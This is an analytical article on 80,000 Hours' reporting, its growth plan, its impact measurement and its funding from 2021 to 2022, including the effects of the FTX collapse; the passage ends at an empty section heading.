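# 80,000 Hours in 2021: its growth plan, the annual review it did not publish, and what followed in 2022

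## Did 80,000 Hours publish an annual review of 2021?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and it ranks risks from advanced AI first. It did not publish a separate annual review of 2021. Staff wrote a brief internal one, and in March 2023 the organization published its first public review of 2021, which also covers 2022.

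Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. People in the movement try to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with their time and money. The organisation's name refers to the number of hours in a typical career. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Since about 2015 it has favoured direct work, especially in research, advocacy and policy.

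In 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours offered four main services, which it calls programmes. The website had articles on global problems and on careers that might help with them. The podcast consisted mainly of interviews with people who worked on those problems. The job board listed selected vacancies. In the advising programme, advisers talked one-on-one with applicants about their plans and introduced them to experts and employers. Marketing mostly brought new people to the website, and had no team of its own until January 2022. 80,000 Hours also had a headhunting service, which drew up lists of candidates for employers. It paused this service in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023.

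People who follow AI safety have a particular reason to care how well all this works. 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI, and in a field that small one source of recruits can matter a good deal. AI safety was already its top-priority problem in 2021, although it narrowed its main focus to AI only in early 2025. Its reach within EA is large. In the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the movement, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for their getting involved, more than named anything else. (That figure is about joining EA, and many of those respondents will not work on AI.)

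Much of the evidence on whether the advice changes careers comes from the organisation's own evaluations, and these have been wrong before. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a page on which staff recorded errors until early 2023, describes the clearest case. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the organisation's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), asked some of the people behind the most valuable career changes in the 2018 review, in more detail, what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some of them gave it a much smaller role than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated, by a factor of two, the organisation's impact on the career changes it tracked. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found out about in 2019 and rebuilt its evaluation system.

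Readers outside the big funders also use the reviews. Edo Arad, who was active in EA Israel, started from figures in the November 2020 review to estimate the value of career advice from a local EA group. The review measures results in units of roughly one peak year of a high-impact career, and gives the number of such years per staff member. Arad lowered this figure to account for a local group's weaker network, lesser skill and different applicants, and estimated that its advice would be 10 to 100 times less effective than 80,000 Hours' own. Arad called the result highly uncertain, but still thought giving such advice was a good use of a local group's time.

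### The documents

80,000 Hours did not publish an annual review of 2021, though the review it released that year is easy to mistake for one. That review reports on 2020 and proposes a two-year plan for growth in 2021 and 2022, so its content about 2021 is mostly intentions. Todd, then chief executive, announced it on the EA Forum in May 2021 in *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* (Todd, 2021). A private version had gone to "a couple of our biggest donors" six months earlier, as 80,000 Hours explains in a footnote. For the public version, staff removed confidential information, updated the fundraising news and added context for outsiders. They left most of the substance unchanged and warned that some of the data and plans were several months old.

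80,000 Hours' own list, *Organisational reviews*, includes no separate annual review of 2021. The entries go back to a six-month review that begins in December 2012. The list has one annual review a year from 2016 to 2020, dated December in the first four years and November in 2020. The next entry is a two-year review of 2021–2022.

80,000 Hours did review 2021 internally. Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for impact evaluation there until late 2022, later described it as a "mini-annual review". Staff tried to spend fairly little time on it and did not use it to reopen major strategic questions. The review is not on the public list on 80,000 Hours' *Evaluations* page. This seems slightly inconsistent with a policy stated on an earlier version of that page: "We share all our evaluations so that others can learn from our mistakes." That version already listed the two-year review, so the policy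 was still there after staff had kept the 2021 review internal. Perhaps they did not count a light internal review as an evaluation.

80,000 Hours published the two-year review on 8 March 2023. The published summary gives a separate result for 2021 only for the website. For the podcast, the job board and the one-on-one calls, it compares 2022 with 2020, and it gives staff numbers for December 2020 and December 2022. An appendix to the full review has staff numbers and a sample of measures for each programme. Separate figures for 2021 also appear in the review that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025, which has tables covering each year from 2020 to 2024.

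### The reasons staff gave

80,000 Hours had not announced that it would skip a year. The explanation came out because a reader, Vaidehi Agarwalla, asked for it in the comments on 80000_Hours (2023), *80,000 Hours two-year review*, the EA Forum post that presented the new document. Agarwalla wrote that the 2020 review had seemed to contain several big changes of view about the organisation's effect on the EA community and how much impact it had. Agarwalla had expected to hear more about these changes and wondered why there was no report in 2021.

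Mayer, by then interim chief executive, replied the same day, "Basically: these just take a really long time!" Mayer said that putting the two years into one public report had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. Mayer added that 80,000 Hours did not fundraise in 2021, and regretted not publishing a blog post about the decision at the time.

Mayer also gave the lengths of recent reviews, excluding appendices. The 2019 review ran to 109 pages, the 2020 review to 42, and the combined review of 2021 and 2022 to 14. These lengths complicate the argument about time, because merging two years saves one round of drafting and checking, but cutting a review from 42 pages to 14 saves work whatever period it covers. Mayer acknowledged that annual reviews would take much less time if they stayed this short. A review of 2021 in the 2023 format would probably have taken far less time than the 2020 review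 did. However, staff may not yet have settled on the shorter format when they decided not to review 2021 separately, and Mayer did not say when they settled on it.

The long reviews took a lot of work, mainly because it is hard to measure how far advice changes a career. In another reply under 80000_Hours' post, Mayer listed problems with the organisation's most ambitious measure, which Arad had used. It takes hundreds of hours to put together and lags by years. It also depends on judgement calls that often differ between raters, or when the same rater repeats them. Most of the underlying case studies cannot be shared publicly and come from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, which may lead people to give flattering answers. Staff had last done this analysis in 2020.

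80,000 Hours did make what Mayer called a "scrappy internal update" to the 2020 cost-effectiveness estimates, but had not agreed on figures it was willing to publish. Mayer thought such figures were not especially valuable to people deciding whether to put money or time into the organisation, chiefly donors and staff. Those people either give the analyses little weight or prefer to look at the source material and do their own.

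This is a fair account of what donors and staff need. It also fits the lack of fundraising, since the November 2020 review began as a document for large donors and there was less reason to write another in a year without an appeal to them. It answers Agarwalla less well. People who are deciding whether to follow the advice, or who work on the same problems at another organisation, usually cannot ask for the source material and have to rely mostly on the public review.

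### What outsiders went without

80,000 Hours publicly released its two-year review nearly 22 months after it released the November 2020 review. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed between the two releases, in November 2022. Bankman-Fried was a major donor to EA causes, and 80,000 Hours had presented him as a positive example of earning to give. The organisation's first public review of 2021 appeared four months after the collapse, when it had an interim chief executive and staff were revising parts of their advice.

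A review written in early 2022 would have recorded what 80,000 Hours thought of its year before it knew how things would turn out, which is difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Nothing suggests that the review would have warned anyone about FTX.

Work on a two-year assessment was under way before FTX collapsed, so the collapse does not explain the delay. In late October 2022 Arden Koehler, who led the website team, was helping to assess the organisation's impact "over the past 2 years". In *Request for input*, Koehler (2022) asked EA Forum readers how 80,000 Hours had influenced the direction of the community, for better or worse.

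Outsiders also contributed observations in the replies. David Reinstein thought that 80,000 Hours had pushed aside causes such as global health and animal welfare, and suspected that this had led some people who cared about them to engage less. Peter Wildeford wrote that the job board was the second most important source of applicants to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, after personal referrals. These are individual impressions, and Koehler had said that the exercise was not meant to be rigorous. But they concern the organisation's influence on the community, which was one of the subjects Agarwalla had wanted news about. A year earlier, a public review of 2021 would have given people like Reinstein and Wildeford something to check their impressions against.

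In 2021, 80,000 Hours was a project of a UK charity and its US affiliate, now known as Effective Ventures. UK charities have to file annual reports, so there is a brief published account of its work for part of that year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), from the UK charity under its former name, covers the twelve months to June 2021. A trustee signed it on 29 March 2022, well before FTX failed. It has one sentence on what 80,000 Hours achieved: staff ran a major update of the user survey, gave headhunting a lower priority, and carried on with the podcast, website, job board and advising, "speaking with hundreds of people". It also has a line or two on aims for the following year.

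The next report, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022), covers the second half of 2021. It has two short paragraphs on 80,000 Hours, with a few growth figures for the year to June 2022. But its list of officers includes a resignation in July 2023, so the charity must have finalised it after the two-year review came out. Neither report can replace a review in which staff discuss what went wrong.

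Some things did go wrong in 2021. On its mistakes page, under the heading of the two-year review, 80,000 Hours records that the accounting software behind its estimate of financial reserves failed that year, and that nobody noticed for some months. The older reviews had led readers to expect this kind of detail. Skipping the review saved hundreds of hours, a real benefit for an organisation with around 15 staff, and a full review on the 2019 model would have been hard to justify. But a few pages on 2021, or even the blog post that Mayer later wished for, would have taken little time and given readers much of what they needed.

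### Reporting since 2023

Mayer said in March 2023 that 80,000 Hours had not decided whether to publish reviews every year or every two years. The next review came out in September 2025, two and a half years after the previous one, and covers 2023 to mid-2025.

In the introduction to that review, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had at first considered publishing nothing that year because it was not fundraising, which was one of the reasons Mayer had given for not publishing a review of 2021. This time, staff decided that a review might still be useful to their audience and to people in EA and AI safety, and produced what they called a "minimal version". They drew largely on existing material and left out future plans and "opinionated reflections". They acknowledged that the result was more positive than a longer review would have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

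That admission matters more now because 80,000 Hours stopped maintaining its mistakes page in early 2023. A note at the top of the page refers readers to the organisational reviews as the best current source of its public thinking about its activities. The 2025 review discusses some disappointments, such as paid advertising that did not attract promising users as cheaply as staff had hoped, but it lacks the old page's detailed entries on what happened, who was affected and what staff changed.

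80,000 Hours has since moved to shorter updates every six months. The first, *Half-year update*, covers the second half of 2025 and is mostly brief notes from each team. It is more timely than anything the organisation published about 2021, and it looks ahead as well as back. It also reports some misses, such as the job board falling short of its target for clicks in the last quarter because the team had put its effort into a new personalised portal for users. As of September 2026, it was the newest entry on the list.

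## What growth did it plan for 2021 and 2022, and why?

In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours planned to add 4.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2021 and another 7.5 in 2022. One FTE is the working time of one full-time staff member. 80,000 Hours later gave the size of its core team in December 2020 as 14 FTE, so hitting both targets would have brought the team to about 26. It planned to raise money for only 3.75 extra FTE in 2021 and 6.5 in 2022, because Todd thought it would hire no more than that in practice.

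80,000 Hours sought $1.73 million in commitments from donors to fund this plan, payable within two years. It would then not need to fundraise again until December 2022, and it expected to end that year with enough reserves to last 12 months without new income. The $1.73 million was a little over half of the organisation's 2020 spending, which it later estimated at $3.15 million, so most of the money for the two years must therefore have come from reserves and earlier promises. Todd expected to reach the target from gifts already agreed and donors already in touch, and did not appeal to the public.

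To make the growth manageable, Todd simplified the reporting lines. Four people now reported to the chief executive: Koehler for the website, Niel Bowerman for one-on-one work, Mayer for internal systems, and Howie Lempel as chief of staff. Lempel managed Rob Wiblin, who headed the podcast. Bowerman's team combined advising with headhunting because the two services had begun to overlap.

80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021, only about two months after the review, so the combined team did not run it alongside advising for long. It did so because early data favoured advising and staff thought they were running too many programmes for a team of their size. The preference for advising was new. In December 2018, the organisation had expected headhunting to be at least as effective as ordinary advising, though it had only preliminary data.

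Peter McIntyre, who had spent most of 2018 on headhunting, took a new post as head of growth, in charge of marketing. Staff hoped that more marketing capacity would help them catch marketing mistakes sooner than they had in 2019. According to its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage in April that year because staff thought it mainly attracted people who would not read much. They did not check this for about eight months. They then found that those subscribers opened emails about as often as others did, and that sign-ups had fallen by about 40% in the meantime.

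### Todd's case for growing

80,000 Hours had wanted to reach this size before. In its December 2018 review, it outlined how it could grow to 25 people within three years: ten advisers or headhunters, ten people working on research and the website to bring in suitable readers, and five on operations and management. Staff chose to grow only moderately in 2019 because they first wanted to improve their impact evaluation and the website's tone and content. Under the 2020 plan, 80,000 Hours would have reached roughly the same size at the end of 2022, a year later than it had first outlined. Todd therefore mainly had to explain why the earlier reasons for limiting growth no longer applied.

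The November 2020 review argued that each programme was achieving its own aims, had an intuitive rationale, and seemed to produce a reasonable number of plan changes, meaning career decisions that people might not have made without 80,000 Hours. Two years earlier, Todd had been less sure how cost-effective the programmes were and more inclined to improve them before expanding. Since then, staff had reworked the impact evaluation, clarified their views on the one-on-one services, and taken steps to limit harmful side effects. Todd expected plan changes per FTE to stay near their 2018–2019 level or fall moderately, so total plan changes would grow about as fast as the staff or slightly slower. On that basis, he thought it "well worth continuing to expand".

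If the team grew from 14 to 26 FTE and each FTE produced 10% fewer plan changes, the total would still rise by about two-thirds. Plan changes per FTE would have to fall by nearly half before the total stopped growing. It is therefore easier to show that hiring would increase the total than to show that each additional person would do more good at 80,000 Hours than somewhere else. The second claim depends on the value of the plan changes as well as their number.

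### How staff measured plan changes

Until 2019, staff rated each plan change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, based on how much extra impact they expected from 80,000 Hours' contribution to it, and added up the ratings. The 2018 evaluation that Cotra had criticized used this system.

According to the mistakes page, 80,000 Hours' main error was being too ready to believe that it had changed the long-term direction of somebody's career, especially when that person already had ties to EA. Others in the movement often help people to change careers, so many of these people might have ended up in the same place without 80,000 Hours. Under a stricter standard, five changes that staff had rated at 100 or more no longer qualified. The December 2018 review had counted 21 changes with that rating. Staff also found that when 80,000 Hours had merely sped up a move, they had not properly allowed for the skills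 and contacts the person would have gained by waiting. They had also muddled their estimates of opportunity cost, probably in their own favour.

In 2019, staff put about one FTE into two replacement systems. One counts "criteria-based" plan changes, which cover more people and are quicker to rate. In the 2022 user survey, as Agarwalla quoted it under 80000_Hours' post, staff counted a change if someone had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. The other covers "top" plan changes, the few that account for most of the expected value. Staff do in-depth case studies of these and ask for stronger evidence that the person's direction changed.

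The peak-year figures that Arad used also come from the case studies. They are measured in DIPYs, or "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", where "discounted" means that years further in the future count for less. In a comment under Todd's announcement, Arad quoted the review's examples of people promising enough for one of their peak years to count as about one DIPY. They include a postdoc working on a top problem at one of the world's 30 best universities, and a PhD student in machine learning at a top-three university who aims to work on AI safety or policy. Advice that adds two such years of work that would not otherwise have happened is worth about two DIPYs before discounting.

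The 2020 analysis estimated that in 2018–2019 the website produced 6.5 DIPYs per FTE, the podcast 4.1, advising 3.8, the job board 2.9 and headhunting 2.5. Mayer gave these figures in a reply under 80000_Hours' post and called them "not robust". Arad's reading of the advising figures shows that such ratios can easily mislead. The estimate for 2016 was 41.5 DIPYs per FTE, but staff had recorded only 0.2 FTE of advising work for that year, compared with 2.5 to 3 in later years. Calls rose much less, from about 100 to about 250.

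### How well the evidence supported the case

In 2020 80,000 Hours tracked 11 net new top plan changes (twelve added, and one removed because it no longer met the criteria) and 188 criteria-based ones. These counts support the claim that the programmes produce results, although plan changes take time to emerge and many of these will have stemmed from earlier work. Arad suggested that if a year of a staff member's time is worth one DIPY, anything above one DIPY per FTE is a success. All five services exceeded that threshold, but 80,000 Hours paused one of them, headhunting, almost at once, so "working on its own terms" was evidently not enough to keep a programme running, let alone to justify expanding it.

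Todd had a fair point about the evaluation, since staff had admitted to a serious outside criticism and built something more sceptical. But the new estimates were still changing. Todd's best guess of plan changes per FTE in 2018–2019 was 20% lower than the guess made a year earlier, while the guess for 2016–2017 had gone up. The 20% is a revision of the estimate for the same two years, not a fall in results, but together the revisions make the later period look worse relative to the earlier one. Todd made no other significant change to the cost-effectiveness estimates, and had become more confident that 80,000 Hours was useful to the most promising newcomers to EA who prioritise the long-term future.

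The claim about side effects is harder to check. One concern was that 80,000 Hours had given its keenest readers a distorted picture of its priorities. In early 2020 Mayer informally polled several highly engaged members of the EA community about how much the organisation valued careers in AI relative to its other long-term priorities, then asked staff the same question. The community members' answers were two to five times higher than the staff's. According to the mistakes page, staff responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode that discussed doubts about EA's focus on AI. These steps were sensible, but they do not show whether readers' impressions changed, and any remaining misunderstanding would spread further with a larger audience.

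The assumption that plan changes per FTE would hold roughly steady had the weakest support. 80,000 Hours thought it had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget, which Todd called disappointing. Staff were unsure why. Their leading explanation was that the audience had grown dramatically between 2015 and 2017, which gave them a one-off chance to reach people who were ready to change course. Arad's comment under Todd's post lists some other guesses from the review:

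- McIntyre, who did most of the advising in 2017, might be unusually good at it.
- Advisers that year pushed work on AI safety more forcefully, and probably pushed some people too hard.
- The website was drawing on popular articles from 2015 and 2016 that had only later found many readers.
- The pattern could partly reflect errors in the estimates.

If the one-off explanation is right, Todd was correct to plan from the lower figures of 2018–2019. But it also implies that results depend on reaching new people, and that adding staff without adding readers would bring diminishing returns. The post of head of growth makes good sense in that light. The guess about older articles raises a different difficulty. In December 2018, 80,000 Hours expected that even if it cut its work back dramatically, its website and community would go on producing about 1,000 points a year under the old rating system.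 That is roughly half of what it tracked in 2018. If so, dividing all plan changes by current staff gives too much credit to the people now on the payroll, and says rather little about what the next recruit would add. (New articles may also pay off for years, so for writers the error could run the other way.)

The evidence of room to grow was better for advising. About 3,800 people joined the waiting list in 2018, and staff judged about a tenth of them especially worth advising. In 2020, 80,000 Hours counted 909 applications and 284 calls. The team also missed its target for calls that year, which suggests that a shortage of advisers' time was at least part of the problem. More advisers could plausibly have helped, but the 2018 plan allowed three years for advice to take full effect, so the changes in career plans from someone hired in 2022 might not all show up until 2025.

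### Could it hire that fast?

80,000 Hours aimed to add 2.5 FTE in 2020 but added only about one, which Todd listed among the year's bigger mistakes. For 2021 it planned more than four times the growth it had achieved in 2020, and it planned to grow faster still in 2022.

According to the mistakes page, several teams had not given hiring enough priority. The internal systems team ran two hiring rounds, in late 2019 and early 2020, and hired nobody. Staff later concluded that they should have looked for unusually capable people who were committed to the mission, rather than people with experience as office managers or personal assistants. They changed the process and made a hire in September 2020. The technical team's lead was overstretched for two years, but the team tried out contractors and did not run a full hiring round until October 2020, when the candidate turned down the offer. The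 lead was also planning to leave during 2021, so 80,000 Hours expected to start its growth plan with less technical capacity than it wanted.

Fixing the process in one team was encouraging, though one hire is weak evidence. Staff also said they would rather miss a hiring target than make a mediocre hire. This seems a sound policy for a small organisation, but it makes the targets less certain. In 2018 they had thought that about five hires a year was manageable, with each of five team leads making one and spending around 20% of their time on it. They feared that hiring many more than five would take up most of their time and put the culture at risk. The 2021 target was within that limit, but the 2022 target was well above it. If the 2021 hiring went to plan, the bigger team would have more managers to share the work.

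### Recruiting from other EA organisations

Commenting on Todd's announcement, an anonymous reader wrote that 80,000 Hours had reportedly approached staff whom other EA organisations badly needed. The reader cited a recent hire from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and asked how 80,000 Hours weighed such losses against its aim of filling roles at those organisations.

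Michelle Hutchinson, who had offered that recruit the job, declined to discuss an individual's decision but addressed the general issue. Hutchinson hated that 80,000 Hours' hiring sometimes made things difficult for others, and thought candidates should compare the value of their present job with that of the roles they could help fill from 80,000 Hours, taking into account the downsides of moving. Hutchinson also saw a problem specific to careers organisations, that people may take a job offer from one as well-researched advice. Many staff therefore tried to point out their own bias, avoid comparing the impact of the two jobs, and make clear whether they were recruiting or advising.

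Hutchinson's career had shaped this view. After about six years at two other EA organisations, Hutchinson had found the advising job only because 80,000 Hours asked for suggestions of candidates, and thought it a shame that nobody had proposed it earlier. Hutchinson thought staff should decide for themselves whether to move, but they may not learn what else they could do if other organisations never approach them.

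Mathias Kirk Bonde agreed that the people being recruited should weigh the options themselves, and thought competition for talent was healthy. Gregory Lewis went further, arguing that if an organisation turns away its best applicant to spare another employer, it gets a weaker employee, the applicant loses a job they wanted, and donors' money buys less than it could. Agreements not to recruit from one another also tend to hold down pay, and in many countries they may break competition law. Lewis added that it is fine for people to move for a higher salary, even if they expect to do less good in the new job.

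This is a strong case against holding back from recruiting, and Hutchinson's safeguards seem reasonable, though they depend on staff remembering to use them. But the growth plan's estimate of opportunity cost, which 80,000 Hours had already got wrong once, should still include the other organisation's loss. Arad thought both Hutchinson and the new recruit might be worth more than one DIPY a year. If they would have produced that much in their old jobs, it has to be subtracted from the 3.8 DIPYs per FTE that the review estimated for advising. Advising is still ahead on those figures, but by less than the ratio alone suggests.

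## How fast did staff and spending grow, and who paid?

80,000 Hours grew slowly in the first year of its growth plan and fast in the second. In 2021 spending rose by 8%, from $3.15 million to $3.41 million, and the number of full-time-equivalent staff rose by 5%, from 13.8 to 14.5. In 2022 spending almost doubled, to $6.66 million, and staff rose by 43%. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* page, which staff update about once a year. The last column of the table below is income minus spending.

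| Year | Spending ($m) | Income ($m) | Staff (FTE) | Surplus or deficit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.39 | 7.18 | 11.8 | +4.79 |
| 2020 | 3.15 | 5.21 | 13.8 | +2.06 |
| 2021 | 3.41 | 1.21 | 14.5 | −2.20 |
| 2022 | 6.66 | 4.72 | 20.7 | −1.94 |
| 2023 | 9.06 | 17.80 | 28.0 | +8.74 |
| 2024 | 10.38 | 12.74 | 31.0 | +2.36 |

Most of the extra spending in 2022 went on marketing. 80,000 Hours spent about $120,000 on it in 2021 and $2.65 million in 2022, mainly on free books, sponsored placements with YouTubers and other content creators, and digital ads. That $2.53 million increase was roughly 78% of the $3.25 million increase in total spending. Spending on everything else rose 22%, from about $3.29 million to $4.01 million.

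Todd's plan can hardly have allowed for this, since marketing in 2022 alone cost more than the $1.73 million the plan sought from donors for two years. 80,000 Hours created the post of head of growth in 2020, but it did not work out, and its holder left the role. In mid-2021 the organisation decided to hire someone else to work on outreach full-time. That person started in January 2022 with small trials, and by May the newsletter was on course to gain subscribers at four times the previous yearly rate. Staff then decided to spend much more, so 80,000 Hours did most of its marketing in the second half of the year.

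The 22% rise in other spending is less than one might expect when staff grew by 43% and salaries also went up. The exchange rate probably explains some of the gap. The accounts convert pounds to dollars at each year's average rate, and the pound was worth about 10% less in 2022 than in 2021. New recruits may also have earned less than existing senior staff.

### Planned and actual hiring

80,000 Hours reported that its core team grew from 14 FTE in December 2020 to 25 in December 2022, an increase of 11. Its plan was "to add 4.5 FTE in 2021, and 7.5 in 2022", which is slightly ambiguous. If these were separate targets for each year, 80,000 Hours added one fewer than the 12 it wanted and slightly more than the 10.25 it had budgeted for. If 7.5 was the total for both years, it added 3.5 more than planned.

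The first reading fits the sources better because it is the ordinary meaning of the sentence and gives a team close to the size staff had envisioned since 2018. On the second reading, 80,000 Hours would have added only three FTE in 2022, fewer than in 2021, which would be odd in a plan to put more weight on growth. 80,000 Hours also wrote that it expected to hire "no more than that many over the next two years", which could equally mean 6.5 in total or 3.75 and 6.5 together.

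The hiring came later than planned. The accounts give 20.7 FTE for 2022. If that is the average for the year, and the team grew steadily to 25 by December, it started the year with 16 or 17. That would mean a net gain of two or three FTE in 2021, against a target of 4.5, and eight or nine in 2022, against a target of 7.5. This estimate is rough because the core team figures and the accounts may not cover quite the same people.

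Departures held back growth in 2021. In a comment under the two-year review, Koehler wrote that the website team had lost two senior people that year, in addition to Wiblin, who moved to the podcast full-time. Koehler was managing a team for the first time and spent most of the year hiring and setting up systems. 80,000 Hours later said that the advising team, by contrast, had grown in both years.

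80,000 Hours' own documents give three staff figures for 2022: 20.7, 24.1 and 25. The 25 is the size of the core team on a date in December. The 20.7, from the accounts, covers the whole year and includes primary staff and the hours that the parent charities' staff worked for 80,000 Hours. The 24.1, from the review that 80,000 Hours published in 2025, also includes contractors. That review gives 14.7 for 2020 and 16.1 for 2021. The gap between the two yearly series widened from about one FTE in 2020 to six in 2023, so contractors seem to have done a growing share of the work. Both series show much faster growth in 2022 than in 2021. The growth rate rose from 5% to 43% in the accounts and from 10% to 50% in the review.

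### How it paid for 2021

80,000 Hours took in $1.21 million in 2021, its lowest income since 2016 and only about a third of what it spent that year. As planned, it covered the rest from reserves, having taken in $6.85 million more than it spent over 2019 and 2020. The low income was therefore a choice, not a sign of trouble with donors.

Open Philanthropy had supplied much of the reserve. Its grants database lists general support of $4.80 million in 2019 and $3.46 million in 2020, about two-thirds of what 80,000 Hours took in over those years. It lists nothing for 2021. Several smaller donors gave that year, including staff members who gave up part of their salaries, but Open Philanthropy's earlier grants in effect paid for a large part of 2021's spending too.

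Until 2024, the accounts page made 80,000 Hours look as if it had less money to spare than it did. The page gave income for 2019 as $5.18 million, leaving out a $2 million donation that had arrived through the parent charity. 80,000 Hours says the mistake did not affect its planning, because it planned using its net assets, which were correct throughout.

### The money available in EA

80,000 Hours took in this little when EA donors had more to give than ever. Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, up from perhaps $10 billion in 2015. About $22.5 billion of this belonged to Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, through which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. Another $16.5 billion belonged to Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX.

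Todd described the figures as extremely rough and thought that the total "could easily be off by $10 billion". He warned that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a market crash, and that its founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down the price. Little of the money was being given away yet. In early 2020, Todd had estimated giving at about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total.

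Todd's main conclusion was that money had grown faster than the number of people able to use it well. He would typically want more than $3 million a year in donations, and often more than $10 million, in exchange for someone who could run a large project or judge grants. A careers organisation has an obvious interest in this view, but Todd had argued since 2015 that EA had more money than people to spend it. If he was right, donors had good reason to pay for finding more people.

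Funders' plans grew quickly over the following months. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). In May, Karnofsky and Berger (2022) reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy had recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, after forecasting over $200 million. Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double the 2021 amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025.

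The same month, *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) called for "judicious ambition". MacAskill recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people had worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent and eaten cheap baguettes and hummus for lunch. He thought such frugality had since become less valuable, and saving staff time more valuable. He also wanted projects that could absorb large sums, even if they were somewhat less effective per dollar. He worried about extravagance and about weak projects continuing, but thought EA was more likely to fail by doing too little. He expected funding to grow, but noted that it could fall a lot over the next five years, "especially if FTX crashes". MacAskill had co-founded 80,000 Hours and was a member of the Future Fund's team, so he was not a detached observer.

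80,000 Hours republished MacAskill's essay on its own site. Its marketing in 2022 closely matches his advice. Staff ran small trials, found that the approach seemed to work, and then spent heavily on marketing, which needed a lot of money but few people. It is unclear whether the essay influenced them, since the first trials began months before it appeared.

### The forecast that failed

By the spring of 2022 80,000 Hours needed more money than it had planned for, even leaving marketing aside. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours lists three errors in the cost projection behind the plan:

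- Staff assumed that salaries would rise by 7% from 2021 to 2022. They rose by 15%.
- They expected no increase in office costs, but then had to alter the office to fit more people in.
- To estimate spending in 2023, they applied a smaller percentage increase than they had used in the past.

The error about pay is the most striking, but probably not the most expensive. Even if salaries had made up all of the $4.01 million spent outside marketing in 2022, the difference between 7% and 15% would have come to less than $0.3 million that year. The third error may have mattered more. The plan aimed to end 2022 with a year's reserves, enough to pay for 2023, so any shortfall in the 2023 estimate made the target too low by the same amount.

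To make up for the errors, 80,000 Hours raised $1.25 million in mid-2022, about seven months before it had expected to fundraise again. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support* (2022) records that the money came from Open Philanthropy, with an award date of May. In June, Open Philanthropy gave a further $3 million for marketing and advertising, according to its *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* (2022). This exceeded what 80,000 Hours spent on them that year. Staff had approached funders separately for marketing because it used money so differently from the rest of the organisation and had become such a large part of its spending.

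The two grants equal 90% of 80,000 Hours' income in 2022. Without them, its income for 2021 and 2022 together would have been $1.68 million, close to the $1.73 million in the plan. The match may be partly luck, since donors could have paid some of what they had promised before 2021. By this estimate, other fundraising went as Todd had expected, and Open Philanthropy covered both the forecasting errors and the new marketing budget.

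Even with the extra $1.25 million, reserves were probably low by the end of 2022. The surpluses and deficits in the accounts since 2012 add up to about $8.9 million at the end of 2020 and $4.7 million at the end of 2022. The 2022 figure is about half of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2023, though these totals don't account for currency movements, and funders paid for marketing separately.

### FTX and the change of leadership

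Todd stepped down as chief executive in May 2022, and Lempel, the chief of staff, replaced him. Six months later FTX collapsed. The Future Fund's team resigned, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September. Open Philanthropy later opened a programme for grantees who had lost funding.

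80,000 Hours lost its chief executive again when Lempel went on leave to become interim chief executive of Effective Ventures' UK charity. Mayer took over at 80,000 Hours as interim chief executive. Staff had to spend much more time dealing with the management of the wider group. In October 2023 Lempel decided not to come back, and in January 2024 Niel Bowerman became the permanent chief executive. Four people had led 80,000 Hours within 20 months. In 2025 the organisation acknowledged that this turnover had made it harder to draw up ambitious long-term plans.

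80,000 Hours had also held up Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give and interviewed him on its podcast. Todd's 2021 article on funding called the success of FTX "arguably a huge vindication of the idea of earning to give", although he thought the extra money made that path less valuable for other people. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours said that featuring Bankman-Fried so prominently had been a mistake, which it deeply regretted. Staff also regretted some of the ways they had handled the interview. They removed most references to him, kept his profile and the podcast page online as a public record, and changed how they vetted such stories.

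The public list on 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* page gives little sign that FTX money paid for the growth. It puts Bankman-Fried's gifts from before 2017 in the £100,000 to £400,000 bracket, and shows that Alameda Research, his trading firm, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. Together these gifts total at most £500,000, out of the roughly £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026. The list includes neither the FTX Foundation nor the Future Fund.

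However, the list cannot settle the question, because it leaves out donors who gave £25,000 or less and includes several anonymous ones, one of whom gave between £1 million and £2 million. It also omits gifts to other parts of the group that included 80,000 Hours. Kahn reported that the Future Fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, another project in that group. Still, the two Open Philanthropy grants made up so much of the income in 2022 that any unidentified FTX money could have paid for only a small part of that year's growth.

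### Budgets and spending after 2022

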